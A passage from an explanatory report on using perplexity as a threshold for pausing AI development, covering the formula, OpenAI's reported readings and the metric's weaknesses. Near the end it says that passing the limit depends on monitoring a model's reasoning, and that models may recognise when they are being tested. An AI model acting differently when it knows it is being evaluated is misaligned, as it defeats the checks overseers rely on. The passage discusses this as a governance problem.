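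Altman and Brockman would measure progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. OpenAI uses its logarithm, which is the same as the loss that researchers forecast with scaling laws:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on through all n tokens. Better predictions give a lower number. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published a week before the proposal, reports OpenAI's readings. The middle column below converts them to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

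| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Expected to bring further major capabilities |

Perplexity is practical for a pause because evaluators can measure it during training, so a developer could stop at an agreed value before anyone had written tests for the capabilities that came next. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a cap on FLOP does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly right for pacing but thinks it is much better than compute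 alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Its weaknesses are serious, and Pachocki acknowledges several of them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the readings come from OpenAI's internal code, and that developers use different training data and test sets. A reading of 0.76 at Anthropic would therefore not mean the same as 0.76 at OpenAI. A regulator could test every model on one secret collection of text, but would still have to allow for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

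Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore let developers keep making models more capable after pre-training. The aim is to limit AI relative to people, but perplexity doesn't measure how a model's abilities compare with theirs. Pachocki admits that it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity level, so a regulator could not tell from perplexity alone where to set the first limit.

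Passing that limit depends on monitorability, meaning how well people can see and understand what a model is doing. Pachocki suggests waiting for a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. This resembles the conditions on safety research that Finke rates as the most accurate. It also shares their difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether the new method works on models that may recognise that they are being tested.

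UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki has separately written that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is necessary.
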